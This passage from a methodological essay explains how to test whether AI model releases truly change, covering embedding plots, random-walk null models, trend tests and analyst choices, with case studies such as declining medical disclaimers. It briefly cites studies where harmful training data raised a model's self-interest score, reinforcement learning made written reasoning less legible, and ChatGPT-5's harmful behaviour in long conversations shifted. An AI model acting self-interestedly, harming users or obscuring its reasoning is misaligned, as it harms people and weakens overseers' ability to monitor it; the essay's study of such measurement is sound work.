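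Bookstein also warns that when groups differ in size, the smallest group tends to end up at the extreme of an axis. A release could therefore stand out simply because it has fewer answers than the others.

As a remedy, Cardini and Polly (2020), in *Cross-validated Between Group PCA Scatterplots*, propose placing each specimen on axes computed from the other specimens. A simpler check is whether the groups are visible in an ordinary PCA of all the individual points. *The evolution of the vestibular apparatus in apes and humans* applies this check to inner ears. The check could miss a small real difference, because an ordinary PCA favours whatever varies most, which in a set of answers may be the topic.

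### What t-SNE and UMAP preserve

Like UMAP, t-SNE is designed to keep each point near its original neighbours. For each point, it uses a bell curve centred there to give every other point a probability of being a neighbour. A setting called perplexity, often 30, fixes the effective number of neighbours, and t-SNE widens or narrows each curve to match it. It then searches for a two-dimensional layout with similar neighbour probabilities.

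Gaps on the plot can be misleading. With a bell curve of width 1, a point at distance 1 has a weight of 0.61, and a point at distance 5 has a weight of 0.000004. The weight at distance 10 is even closer to zero, so the difference between 5 and 10 has almost no effect on the layout. Cluster sizes are unreliable too, because the method widens the curve in sparse regions and narrows it in dense ones, which makes tight and loose groups look alike. Five releases can't have 30 neighbours each, so these methods are better suited to plotting thousands of answers or hundreds of training checkpoints.

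Any method of plotting in two dimensions distorts some distances. Measurements of an unchanged version are all about the same distance apart, but at most three points in a plane can be equally far apart. Four points come closest to this in a square, whose diagonals are 41% longer than its sides. With five points, the longest distance must be at least 62% longer than the shortest.

Biologists use these plots to display the gene activity of individual cells, but disagree about their value. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argued that reducing thousands of dimensions to two distorts the data so badly that the plots are counterproductive even for exploration. They forced cells into the outline of an elephant and found that, by their measures, the elephant plot represented the data about as well as t-SNE or UMAP did. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) replied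 in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* that those measures were inadequate. They agreed that t-SNE and UMAP don't preserve distances, but showed that both methods keep neighbouring cells and cells of the same type together much better than the elephant plot does.

The reply is persuasive about neighbours, so these plots can help an analyst find groups of similar answers to read. But a trajectory consists of distances, directions and an order, and t-SNE and UMAP lose most of that information.

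An analyst can still use such a plot to form a hypothesis and then test it in the full space. Kishino, Takase and colleagues did this for quantization in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, the retitled 2026 version of their study of probability-based maps. On their t-SNE plot, storing the weights at lower precision seemed to move all the models in a family the same way. When they compared the shifts using the full vectors, the average cosine was between 0.91 and 0.98 within a family and 0.67 among models chosen regardless of family. Much of the movement was therefore common to all the models, which the plot alone would not have shown.

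### The spiral in pretraining

In the original 2025 version of the study, Kishino and colleagues reported that language models follow a spiral during pretraining, the first stage of training on large amounts of text. They used Pythia, a family of open models with checkpoints saved throughout training. For each model size, they reduced the checkpoints to three dimensions with t-SNE, then applied PCA to the second half of the path, from step 67,000 to step 143,000. The first component followed the direction of progress, and the other two traced rough circles. One turn took 12,000 to 30,000 steps, depending on the model.

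PCA of an ordinary random walk also gives wavy components, but their periods would be too long to explain the reported ones. The third component completes one and a half cycles over the whole path, which for 76,000 steps is about 51,000 steps per cycle.

However, t-SNE had already distorted the path. In the revised version, Kishino and colleagues varied the perplexity from 20 to 50 and found the spiral's period grew with it. A cycle in the training itself would not depend on a plotting setting. They now call the spiral primarily a visualization artefact, though they suggest it may reflect the difficulty of fitting a heavily folded path into three dimensions.

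They did not apply the same two steps to a simulated path, which would be the most direct test. An ordinary random walk would be the wrong simulation because squared distances late in Pythia's training grow roughly as the interval raised to the power 0.2. When the interval becomes 32 times longer, the squared distance roughly doubles, whereas in a random walk it would grow 32-fold. Without a suitable simulation, the evidence gives no reason to think that the spiral exceeds what the method produces by itself.

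The two-dimensional t-SNE plot had a similar problem. The paths of the two largest models appeared to jump, but the jumps disappeared in three dimensions.

PCA plots can also hide real differences. When Kishino and colleagues applied PCA to all the Pythia models together, the paths for different model sizes overlapped on the leading axes and separated only on later ones. Yet the final versions of the smallest and largest models differed by 1.7 bits per byte, at least 24 times the difference between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart after the early part of training.

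### Anthropic's value axes

The axes in Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) hold a much smaller share of the variation but have much more data behind them. Anthropic started with 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in earlier conversations, such as encouragement and accuracy, and grouped them into 339. It then took 309,815 conversations about subjective tasks, divided equally among three models and 20 languages, and had Claude label each of the 339 values as present or absent. After controlling for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, Anthropic reduced the labels to four axes:

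- deference or caution
- warmth or rigour
- depth or brevity
- candour or execution

These four axes hold 15% of the variation, far more than the roughly 1.2% (4/339) expected if the 339 labels were unrelated and equally variable. The 83.5% for five releases, however, is what a random walk would produce. Such shares are informative only when compared with a suitable null model, and even then they don't show whether the models differ along the axes.

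Anthropic compared the models' average positions, measured in standard deviations across all conversations. The largest was 0.24, for Opus 4.7 on the caution side of the first axis. Opus 4.6 was 0.09 on the deference side, so the two versions were 0.33 apart. With about 100,000 conversations per model, the sampling error on this difference is only about 0.004, too small for chance to explain it. But if the positions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a randomly chosen Opus 4.6 one only about 59% of the time. Differences among the three models account for about 3% of the variation on this axis.

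A plot of the three averages alone would show three well-separated points but not this overlap. Anthropic acknowledges that the differences are small compared with the variation between conversations.

The differences between models are more certain than the names of the axes. Claude labelled the conversations, and its errors may differ between models, as other judges' errors do. Anthropic points out that the results match the impressions of users and staff, who describe Opus 4.7 as more hedged and Sonnet 4.6 as warm. This is useful support, but people who already know a model's reputation may not judge it independently.

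### Axes and comparisons that hold up

PCA finds the directions in which these versions happen to differ, so the analyst should choose the axes before looking at the versions. They could come from an earlier family of models, or from pairs of answers written to differ in one trait, such as hedging. When Moore and Ahmed took the axes from the first half of a simulated random walk and applied them to the second half, most of the apparent concentration on the first axis disappeared. Five releases are too few to split this way. Splitting each version's answers instead would reduce the effect of noise but leave the arch, because both halves would come from the same versions and contain the same drift.

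Fixed axes also make later comparisons possible. Anthropic suggests profiling each new model before and after release. Recalculating the axes each time could change an older model's position even though its answers had not changed. However, a new model may change in a direction that the old axes don't capture. The analyst can check for this by subtracting the squared movement along the axes from the total squared displacement, after correcting both for noise.

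When the axes are computed from the versions themselves, the analyst can simulate the null distribution. Each simulation generates random updates of the same lengths as the measured ones (corrected for noise), adds noise at the level found in null runs, and recomputes the axes. This is repeated thousands of times. The p-value is the fraction of simulations in which the two axes explain at least as large a share of the variation as they do in the real data. *Theory and evidence of amplitude control by frequency detuning*, a study of simulated brain cells, uses 10,000 permutations in a similar test of the share explained by each component. The effective dimension of real updates is usually unknown, so it is worth running the simulations with several values.

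Two simpler null models don't work here. Shuffling the release dates doesn't change the shares of variance, since PCA ignores dates. Parallel analysis, the other, compares the data with unstructured noise. SOCR, an online statistics resource at the University of Michigan, teaches it as a way to choose the number of components. For five releases, the noise would put about 25% of the variance on each axis, so a random walk with 65% on the first would look like a real finding. Checking such a path for a trend requires a separate test.

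A plot should also come with a table of the distances in the full space. In the random walk of five releases, the table would show each update as half the distance from the first release to the last, while the plot makes it look closer to a third. The distances in the table need the noise correction too.

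## Whether a handful of releases can show a trend

An analyst might use a series of releases to claim that the versions differ, or that the developer's models are moving in a direction later releases will continue. Collecting more answers from each version helps show a difference but does very little to show a continuing trend.

Take a single trait, such as the percentage of answers that include a warning. Suppose each update changes it by v on average, with a standard deviation of w from one update to the next, and each measurement has a noise variance of s². After n updates, the natural estimate of v is the total change from the first release to the last, divided by n. The variance of this estimate is

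w²/n + 2s²/n²

With w at 3 points, s at 1 point and four updates, the standard error of the trend is 1.54 points. Collecting 100 times as many answers cuts s to 0.1 and the standard error of the difference between two versions from 1.41 to 0.14. But the standard error of the trend falls only to 1.50, because the updates themselves still vary. Sixteen updates with the original number of answers would reduce it to 0.76.

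Even with perfect measurements, a trend as large as the typical random variation (v = w) takes about eight updates to detect, and a trend half that size takes about 31. These figures use the earlier rule that a design can detect an effect of 2.8 standard errors with 80% power. The analyst also has to estimate w from the same updates, so the actual numbers are somewhat higher.

### Unbroken runs

Suppose each update is equally likely to raise or lower the trait, regardless of earlier updates. A series of n releases has n − 1 updates, so there are 2^(n−1) equally likely patterns of rises and falls. In two of these patterns, the trait moves in the same direction throughout.

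| Releases | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an unbroken run | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| Expected unbroken runs among 20 traits | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

The chance that a score moves in the same direction throughout by luck falls below 5% only with seven or more releases. The audit of four open model families covered only three generations of each, so we would expect half of its score series to show this pattern by luck.

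Testing many traits makes a false trend much more likely. With 20 independent traits and four releases, the chance of at least one unbroken run is 99.7%, and it takes 11 releases to bring that chance below 5%. The analyst could instead test whether there are more runs than expected. Nine or more runs among the 20 traits would occur only about 4% of the time if the traits were independent. However, traits such as length, hedging and the number of caveats tend to move together, so nine runs might reflect one chance sequence of updates.

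An embedding gives the analyst far more than 20 traits to choose from. Unless the positions of five releases line up in some special way, there is a direction along which they are evenly spaced in order of release. The first PCA axis tends to put even a random walk in date order, although PCA doesn't search for such a direction. Bookstein (2012), in *Random walk as a null model for high-dimensional morphometrics of fossil series*, proposes tests for stasis and for a directional trend that use the random walk as the null model.

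Even when there is a trend, an unbroken run is only weak evidence for it. If v is half of w and the variation follows a bell curve, each update has a 69% chance of following the trend. The chance that all three updates between four releases follow it is 33%, compared with a 12.5% chance that all three would move in that direction without a trend. A single reversal is also weak evidence against a trend. *Through Time and Across Traits*, a paper on human evolution, distinguishes directionality (whether the average step differs from zero) from monotonicity (how consistently the steps follow the trend). A weak but persistent pressure can look like noise over short intervals and like a trend over long ones.

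### Why shuffling the releases is the wrong test

The Mann–Kendall test, a common test for trends, counts the pairs of releases in which the later one scores higher, subtracts the pairs in which it scores lower, and compares the result with what random orderings would give. Five releases have 120 possible orderings, of which one rises at every step and one falls at every step, so an unbroken rise or fall gives p = 2/120 = 0.017. But a random walk with no preferred direction produces an unbroken rise or fall over five releases 12.5% of the time, more than seven times as often.

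The test can mistake a random walk for a trend because shuffling treats the versions as unrelated, when a developer may build each one from the last. In a random walk, the fourth and fifth releases share all the earlier updates, so they are usually close together. Shuffling removes this similarity between neighbouring releases. Longer series make the error more likely, because the scores of shuffled series cluster more tightly around zero while those of random walks stay spread out. If the series is long enough, the test reports a trend for almost every random walk, just as it does for a real trend.

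Romano and Tirlea (2024), in *Permutation Testing for Monotone Trend*, prove that the Mann–Kendall test doesn't control false alarms, even in large samples, when successive observations are related. They correct this by dividing the statistic by a standard error that accounts for the relationship. The correction works for series whose average and spread stay constant and in which the influence of each observation fades. A random walk meets neither condition, because its spread grows over time and every update has a permanent effect.

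### Lessons from the fossil record

Palaeontologists faced the same question when they measured how a species' teeth or shells changed through successive layers of rock. Bookstein (1987), in *Random walk and the existence of evolutionary rates*, argued that they had to reject a random walk before they could speak of a rate of evolution, because a random walk has no such rate. Its typical distance from the start grows with the square root of time, so its apparent speed over 16 steps is a quarter of its speed over one. Random walks are hard to reject because they produce jumps, trends and irregular cycles like those people see in fossils.

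*Fitting and comparing models of phyletic evolution* (Hunt, 2006) compares three models of how a trait changes over time. The models are directed change, where the steps have a non-zero average, a random walk, where they average zero, and stasis, where the trait varies around a fixed value. The comparison uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards fit to the data and penalises each parameter.

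In *Identification of the mode of evolution in incomplete carbonate successions*, Hohmann, Koelewijn and colleagues (2024) tested how many points are needed to tell stasis, random walks and directed change apart. They simulated all three kinds of evolution and sampled each at between 5 and 200 points. With five points, the method classified every directed series as a random walk, although the average total change was about seven times the random variation. It needed more than 15 points to recognise stasis reliably. When the true process was a random walk, the method distinguished it best from directed change with 35 to 50 points.

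The small-sample correction to the AIC probably explains most of the failure at five points. A random walk has two parameters, a starting value and a step variance, and directed change adds a third, the average step. With five points, the penalties are 10 and 30, so the method selects directed change only if it makes the data about 22,000 times (e¹⁰) as likely as the random walk does. With 20 points, the data need to be only about four times as likely. So if this method selects the random walk for five releases, that is almost no evidence about how the AI model is changing.

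Support for a true random walk fell as the series grew longer, to an average of about 60% with 200 points. The directed-change model includes the random walk as a special case, so it always fits at least as well. In a long series, the penalty for its one extra parameter limits the random walk's share of the support to about 73%, so this method can never strongly confirm a random walk, though more data can rule one out.

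Even an analyst who is sure of the statistical model may estimate its parameters badly. *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data* (Ergon, 2026) repeated some of Hunt's simulations with ten samples and more realistic measurement error. In about 40% of runs the estimated step variance was negative, which is impossible for a variance, and the slopes were up to 50% higher or lower than those from a more efficient method. In two other simulations with upward true drift and large random steps, both series looked directional, but one went down.

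### Ancestry, gaps and selection

Ergon's formula for a random walk can be used to estimate how much related releases have in common. The covariance of two positions equals the variance of the earlier one, so the positions after four and five updates have a correlation of √(4/5), or about 0.89. Kaplan points out that training pipelines increasingly use a model's own filtered outputs as training data, which is another way for releases to inherit behaviour.

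Releases may not descend from one another in the order they came out. If a developer builds three later releases separately from the first, rather than building each from its predecessor, the chance that all four are in order is about 4%, not 25%. The angles also change. If B and C both descend from A through independent updates of equal size, going from B to C means undoing B's update and adding C's, so the path turns by about 135° even though the developer never reversed direction.

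Shared ancestry also makes agreement between product lines weaker evidence of a trend. A company's large and small models might both fall on some measure at every step across four releases. If the two lines are independent, the chance that both rise at every step or both fall at every step is 3.1%. If both lines get the same training changes at the same time, that chance could be as high as 25%.

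Uneven intervals affect slopes but not calculations based on unbroken runs, which ignore the size of each step. Hohmann and colleagues found that a few long gaps in the rock distorted the record more than many short ones, and made steady change look like sudden jumps. Dating errors can have the same effect. Hohmann and colleagues describe an apparent burst of rapid evolution in fossil plankton that disappeared when a later researcher redated the rocks, because a thin layer had covered more time than anyone thought. A missing release, or the choice between plotting by date and by release number, could create a similar false burst in a model's history.

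Mixing model sizes in a series of releases can create a false trend. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* reports that larger models in the Qwen family deny being sentient more confidently than smaller ones. A series that began with a small Qwen model and ended with a large one could therefore show increasingly confident denials even if training had not changed.

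Choosing which versions to compare after seeing their scores can create a misleading trend. Paul Erdős and George Szekeres proved in 1935 that any sequence of ten different numbers contains four that rise or fall in order. An analyst who picks four "major" releases out of ten this way can therefore always find an unbroken trend if no two scores are equal.

### The decline in medical disclaimers

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) reports a decline in medical disclaimers that looks unusually steady for this kind of finding. The researchers asked 17 language models 500 medical questions, three times each, and counted answers that explicitly said the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. The average rate was 26.3% for the 2022 release, 12.4% for those from 2023, 7.5%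 for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. They report a statistically significant linear decline of 8.1 percentage points a year (R² = 0.944, p = 0.028).

The evidence that the versions differ is strong. With 500 questions, the standard error on 26.3% is about 2 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues also queried every model in the same few weeks of 2025, so the comparison doesn't mix old and new testing conditions.

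The claim of a steady decline is weaker. The reported fit matches a straight line through the four yearly averages, so thousands of answers are reduced to four points. The p-value assumes that those points vary independently around the line. About 11% of four-point random walks with no preferred direction fit a line at least this well. The line also can't continue, because it predicts negative percentages, about −0.3% for 2025 and −8.4% for 2026.

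The yearly averages also depend on which models are included. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model from 2022, while the nine from 2024 came from five developers. One of those nine, Gemini 1.5 Flash, included disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers. If the 2024 average weights the nine models equally, removing Gemini 1.5 Flash lowers it from 7.5% to about 1.3%. The yearly averages still fall without that model, but most of the drop occurs by 2024 and the p-value rises to about 0.06.

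Following one developer avoids some of these problems. For OpenAI's models, the reported rates were 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 16.5% for GPT-4, 14.7% for GPT-4 Turbo and zero for GPT-4.5. On mammograms, GPT-4o's rate fell from 11.7% in the May 2024 version to 1.7% in August and zero in November. These declines are better evidence of a trend than the yearly averages, although four releases could still fall in order by chance. Google's models were less consistent. On chest X-rays, the rate rose from 54.1% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

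Later studies still found disclaimers, but they asked different questions and often counted more kinds of statement. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* found disclaimers in every answer that ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave to 25 text questions about back pain, but in none of their answers to five questions with images. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, GPT-4o included them in 96.9% of its answers about children's hip X-rays. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* found a disclaimer or referral in 99% of answers, but it counted advice to see a doctor, which Sharma and colleagues did not. Part of the decline may therefore be a change in wording, with newer models advising people to see a doctor instead of describing their own limits.

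### Evidence from outside the series

A short series can still support a direction if outside evidence supports the same one. The clearest case is a documented change in training. When Kaplan tested six versions of Qwen with reasoning off, the self-interest score fell with each increase in the share of harmful training data. He trained each version separately from the same starting model, so every ordering of the scores would be equally likely if the data had no effect. Shuffling is therefore the right test, and the chance of the predicted order is 1 in 720. For six successive releases, the chance that every change goes in the predicted direction is 1 in 32, if each change is equally likely to go either way.

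A prediction made before the next release also helps, because the analyst can no longer choose the trait or the starting point to suit the result. Each correct prediction of direction halves the probability of getting the whole run right by luck, so it takes five in a row to get below 5%. An analyst who noticed a fall over four releases should start counting with the fifth. Predicting the size of the change as well is a harder test.

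Intermediate checkpoints, saved during training, can show how a change develops between releases, but checkpoints from one run share a history, so they aren't independent confirmations. Comparing them with models trained in a different way gives better evidence about the cause. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) makes such a comparison for a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a model when an automatic check confirms its answer. The paper's theory predicts that this training can make a model's written reasoning harder to read. Llama and Gemma did write less legible reasoning after this training than after ordinary fine-tuning on example answers. Qwen did not, but the paper had predicted little drift there because the training only sharpened what the model already did, so this exception makes the explanation more convincing.

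Even a well-supported trend lasts only as long as the developer keeps training for it. In a study cited by Kaplan, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

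## How far the findings depend on the analyst's choices

Two analysts can reach different conclusions from the same model answers, because most steps in an embedding study have more than one reasonable option. The analyst chooses the prompts and the number of answers to each before collecting any data, and makes at least eight more decisions afterwards.

| Decision | Three reasonable options |
|---|---|
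| Encoder | MiniLM, mpnet or BGE |
| Text to embed | The whole answer, its first 256 tokens or its first 128 |
| Shared average direction | Keep it, subtract it, or subtract it and rescale to length 1 |
| Version vector | One overall average, one per topic or one per prompt |
| Distance | Euclidean, cosine or the sum of absolute differences |
| Projection | None, ten principal components or two |
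| Reference | The first version, the previous version or the average of all versions |
| Exclusions | None, refusals or answers cut off by a token limit |

Three options at each of eight steps give 3⁸ = 6,561 possible analyses. Some are duplicates (subtracting the average doesn't change a Euclidean distance, for example), and many others will give nearly the same result. But running even a few analyses that differ raises the chance of a false alarm, as repeated testing does. If all 6,561 were equivalent to only 14 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of finding at least one change in an unchanged model would be about 51%.

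Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated experiments with no real effect to see how much such freedom matters. When researchers could report either of two outcomes correlated at 0.5, or their average, they got a false positive 9.5% of the time. An analyst who tries two encoders and their average has much the same freedom. The false-positive rate was 7.7% when researchers could add observations after a non-significant first test, 11.7% when they could adjust for a variable such as gender, and 12.6% when they could drop one of three conditions. When they could do all four, it was 60.7%.

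They also ran a real experiment in which students who listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, by date of birth, than students who listened to another song (p = 0.040). Their first write-up left out a third song and most of the questions they had asked. The result also depended on adjusting for the age of each student's father. Without that adjustment, p was 0.33.

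### One analysis, chosen after seeing the data

An analyst who runs only one test can have the same problem. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) describes researchers who look at their data and run only the analysis that seems natural. With different data, a different analysis would have seemed just as natural. A p-value describes how often a procedure would give a false alarm across all the data that might have occurred, so it has to account for those other analyses.

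Suppose an analyst suspects that an update made a model more cautious, and has prompts on medicine, law, finance and personal safety. The medical answers seem to have moved, which makes sense because bad medical advice is dangerous, so the analyst tests only those. A shift in the legal answers would have been just as easy to explain by worries about liability. If a significant shift on any of the four topics would have led to the same report, the false-alarm rate of this single test is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%.

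Gelman and Loken's examples include two 2013 papers from the same journal on how women's behaviour varies over the menstrual cycle. The two teams had similar theories and methods but excluded participants by different rules and compared different days of the cycle. One team reported an effect among women in general, and the other reported a difference between single and married women. Each team could have reached its result with a single analysis.

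Gelman and Loken point out that researchers who report what they found, regardless of their original plan, can no longer claim that chance would produce their result less than 5% of the time. They are still sympathetic to the argument that a paper should report such findings.

### What changed in the Opus notebooks

Part 2 of *Reading the Grain* (June 2026) checks its findings and reports the failures. Each of four versions of Claude Opus (4.5 to 4.8) kept 15 notebooks of 20 entries, for 1,200 entries in all. After ten notebooks per version, the author wrote down which findings should recur, then tested those predictions on the last five notebooks alone. Most held, including a split between the two older versions and the two newer ones.

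The ranking of versions by how widely their entries spread through embedding space reversed completely when the author treated the shared average direction differently. Treny Ortega (2026), in *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?*, found similar reversals among scientific papers. Changing the point from which angles are measured could change which discipline looked more spread out, even when the original answer had held up with a different selection of papers.

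The choice of centring can change which group looks more spread out when spread is measured by angle. Suppose one group has two texts at (10, 1) and (10, −1), and another has two at (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5). The first pair is 11° apart and the second 28° when measured from (0, 0), but the angles become 28° and 14° when measured from (6, 0). The straight-line distances within the pairs stay at 2 and 1, so an analyst who wants a measure of spread that does not depend on the centring should use those.

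The author also trained a classifier to identify which version had written an entry. It was right 89% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Removing the first fifty words of each entry reduced accuracy to 71%, and also removing length as a clue reduced it to 65%. The author attributes about ten points of the original figure to openings and eight to length, but the drops in the reported percentages are 18 and six points. Based on those percentages, the classifier kept about five-eighths of its advantage over guessing, which is good evidence that the versions do write differently.

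The claim that Opus 4.6 led on 13 of 15 topics depended more on the analyst's choices. An entry counted as covering a topic if a single sentence matched, and Opus 4.6 averaged 2,000 words per entry, compared with 360 for Opus 4.5. If every 100 words had a 10% chance of touching on beauty, 32% of 360-word entries would mention it, compared with 88% of 2,000-word entries. With a mild correction for length, Opus 4.6 led on eight topics, and with a strict one it led on five. Opus 4.8 took the lead on beauty, the topic where Opus 4.6 had been furthest ahead.

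Dividing embedding distance by word count tends to make any long-winded model look repetitive, because the distance has an upper limit however many words the model writes. The essay reports that Opus 4.6 moved only 0.130 through embedding space per thousand words, against 0.477 for Opus 4.5, and concludes that its extra length added no new meaning. Multiplying by the average entry lengths gives about 0.26 per entry for Opus 4.6 and 0.17 for Opus 4.5, so Opus 4.6 moved further with each entry.

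### Single arrows and averaged arrows

For each notebook, the author drew an arrow in embedding space from the early entries (1 to 5) to the late ones (16 to 20). The arrows for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 had a cosine of 0.849, the highest of any pair of versions. Opus 4.7's own notebooks "cohere at only .573", and the essay concludes that Opus 4.7 agrees with Opus 4.8 more than with itself.

But the 0.849 compares averages of 15 notebooks, while the 0.573 involves single notebooks. Averaging removes much of the scatter, so two averages will agree better than two notebooks even if nothing else differs. The fair comparison is between Opus 4.7's average and the average of 15 new notebooks by the same version.

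The expected result is easy to work out. Scale every arrow to length 1, and let ρ be the average cosine between two notebooks by the same version. The squared length of an average of n arrows is the mean of all n² dot products among them. Of these, n pair an arrow with itself and equal 1, while the others average ρ, so the squared length is ρ + (1 − ρ)/n. The dot product with the average of n new notebooks is about ρ, because no notebook is in both. Dividing gives

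expected cosine = ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The essay doesn't define coherence. If 0.573 is the average cosine between pairs of notebooks, then ρ = 0.573 and the expected cosine for 15 notebooks is 8.595/9.022 = 0.95. If it is instead the average cosine between each notebook and the version's average arrow, then it equals the length of that average arrow, provided each notebook's arrow has length 1. In that case 0.573² = 0.328 = ρ + (1 − ρ)/15, which gives ρ = 0.28 and an expected cosine of 0.28/0.328 = 0.85.

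| Notebooks in each average | 1 | 2 | 5 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If 0.573 is the cosine between pairs | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| If 0.573 is the cosine to the average | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.85 |

Opus 4.7's agreement with Opus 4.8, at 0.849, is therefore either clearly lower than its expected agreement with itself or about equal to it. The two versions do seem to move in similar directions. If Opus 4.8's notebooks are as scattered as Opus 4.7's, correcting for the scatter in both averages raises the cosine to 0.89 on the first reading and 0.99 on the second. (The essay calls Opus 4.7 the least consistent of the four, so the true values are probably a little lower.)

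The versions' arrows share no notebooks, so noise alone would put them at about 90° to each other. But all four versions received the same instructions and a growing set of their own entries, and that format may account for some of the shared direction. Having the versions write journals on an assigned subject could test this.

### "Laws" that appeared in shuffled text

Linguists had a similar experience with word embeddings, which they use to study changes in meaning by comparing a word's vectors from different decades. *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change* (Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky, 2016) proposed that common words change more slowly than rare ones, and that words with many senses change faster than other words of the same frequency. *Outta Control* (Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall, 2017) tested both laws and a third, which Dubossarsky had helped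 propose, that words typical of their category change less.

In one study, researchers shuffled five-word snippets of English fiction from 1900 to 1999 among the decades, so that every "decade" contained the same mixture of dates. No word could have changed its meaning between these shuffled decades, yet the correlation between a word's frequency and its apparent change in meaning was −0.747, compared with −0.748 in the real text.

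| Predictors of apparent change | Variation explained, real text | Variation explained, shuffled text |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 67% | 56% |
| Frequency and number of senses | 68% | 60% |
| Frequency and typicality | 65% | 60% |

Rare words appear in fewer snippets, so their vectors are noisier. Dubossarsky and colleagues prove that the expected cosine distance between two samples of an unchanged word equals the total variance of its vector. The same bias makes an unchanged model seem to change. The analysts also strengthened the correlation between word frequency and apparent change, from −0.295 to −0.793 in 30 samples drawn from a single year, by compressing the vectors to 300 numbers.

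Someone tracking model versions could easily propose a similar law, for example that models change most on open-ended questions. Answers to those questions vary more, so with few answers per prompt they will seem to shift more between versions even if the model hasn't changed. To check for this, the analyst can pool each prompt's answers from both versions, split them at random, as in a permutation test, and see whether the answers to open-ended questions still seem to shift most.

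*A Wind of Change* (2019) points out that when a word really has changed, shuffling mixes its old and new senses in both periods and makes each period more varied than it was. If two model versions' average answers are δ apart, pooling equal numbers of answers from each raises the variance from tr(Σ) to tr(Σ) + δ²/4. With tr(Σ) = 0.2 and δ = 0.5, the increase is nearly a third. The shuffled control therefore exaggerates the noise on the prompts that changed most. Null runs within each version avoid this problem.

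The linguists' dispute isn't entirely settled. *Word Embeddings* (2020) argues that averaging several aligned sets of vectors makes them more stable and clearly separates the real text from the control. Frequency may therefore have a real effect, but this result doesn't support an effect as large as the original analysis reported.

### Choices made while scoring

Scoring named behaviours involves fewer geometric choices, but the analyst still has to choose a judge and write its instructions. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such choices lead to a wrong conclusion. They had 18 language models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science, with five to seven prompts per task. They then used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones,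 and compared the results with those from human labels.

The main measure averages two error rates: how often the model's labels produce a significant difference that the human labels don't show, and how often they miss or reverse one that the human labels show. This average was 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest, while random labels would score 53%. GPT-4o, one of the best models, produced a false difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none, about five times the conventional 5% false positive rate.

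An analyst could get a significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true difference by choosing a particular combination of model and prompt. For 68.3% of the hypotheses with a true difference, at least one combination gave a significant difference in the opposite direction. Restricting the choice to the seven best models still allowed false differences in 69.7% of cases.

These figures count an error whenever the two sets of labels gave p-values on opposite sides of 0.05, even if their estimates were similar. Errors were most common near that threshold, but they also occurred far from it, where they are harder to dismiss. Newer models probably label more accurately than the ones tested, though accuracy accounted for only about 8% of the variation in errors that the regression explained, and prompt style for less than 1%.

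Human labels helped more. Using just 100 human labels and no model labels kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% for mixing the two without a correction. The available corrections brought false positives down to the intended level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

### Running every reasonable analysis

One response to this freedom of choice is a multiverse analysis, in which the researcher lists the reasonable options at each step, runs every combination and reports all the results. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) distinguishes this approach from many-analyst studies, in which separate teams answer the same question with the same data.

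In the worked example with versions A, B and C, the analyst wants to know which update was larger and can choose between two version vectors and three ways of measuring distance.

| Version vector | Distance | A to B | B to C | Larger update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single average | Euclidean | 1.41 | 1.00 | A to B |
| Single average | Cosine | 0.040 | 0.005 | A to B |
| Single average | Cosine after centring | 1.55 | 0.68 | A to B |
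| Table of prompt averages | Euclidean | 1.41 | 3.16 | B to C |
| Table of prompt averages | Cosine | 0.033 | 0.069 | B to C |
| Table of prompt averages | Cosine after centring | 0.53 | 1.79 | B to C |

The results split three to three according to the choice of version vector, and the distance measure doesn't change the answer. Only the table keeps movements that cancel out across prompts, so the analyst should report both results and explain the difference.

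The analyses in a larger multiverse share data, so it is hard to judge how many significant results would be surprising. Running the same combinations on null runs gives a baseline. If 300 of the 6,561 analyses find a change between two versions, but null runs often give 300 as well, the result is little evidence of a real change.

Treny Ortega's comparison of ten encoders on 500,000 papers shows that whether a finding holds across encoders can depend on the question. The encoders arranged whole disciplines in similar ways, but within a discipline and period, two encoders' lists of the 25 papers closest to a given paper had only eight in common on average. Similarly, in version tracking, different encoders may produce the same broad grouping of model families but different lists of the answers that changed most.

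Conclusions can also depend on a single conventional choice. In *Which Text Matters* (2026), a study of central bank communication, scoring tone with a different but equally standard dictionary would have reversed the conclusion about whether tone matters. The paper recommends giving the statistical model all the competing measures instead of choosing one. A multiverse analysis can also expose failures that a single analysis would hide. In *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), one language model trained to classify texts failed completely in 36 cases because of poor settings, and published studies rarely document such failures.

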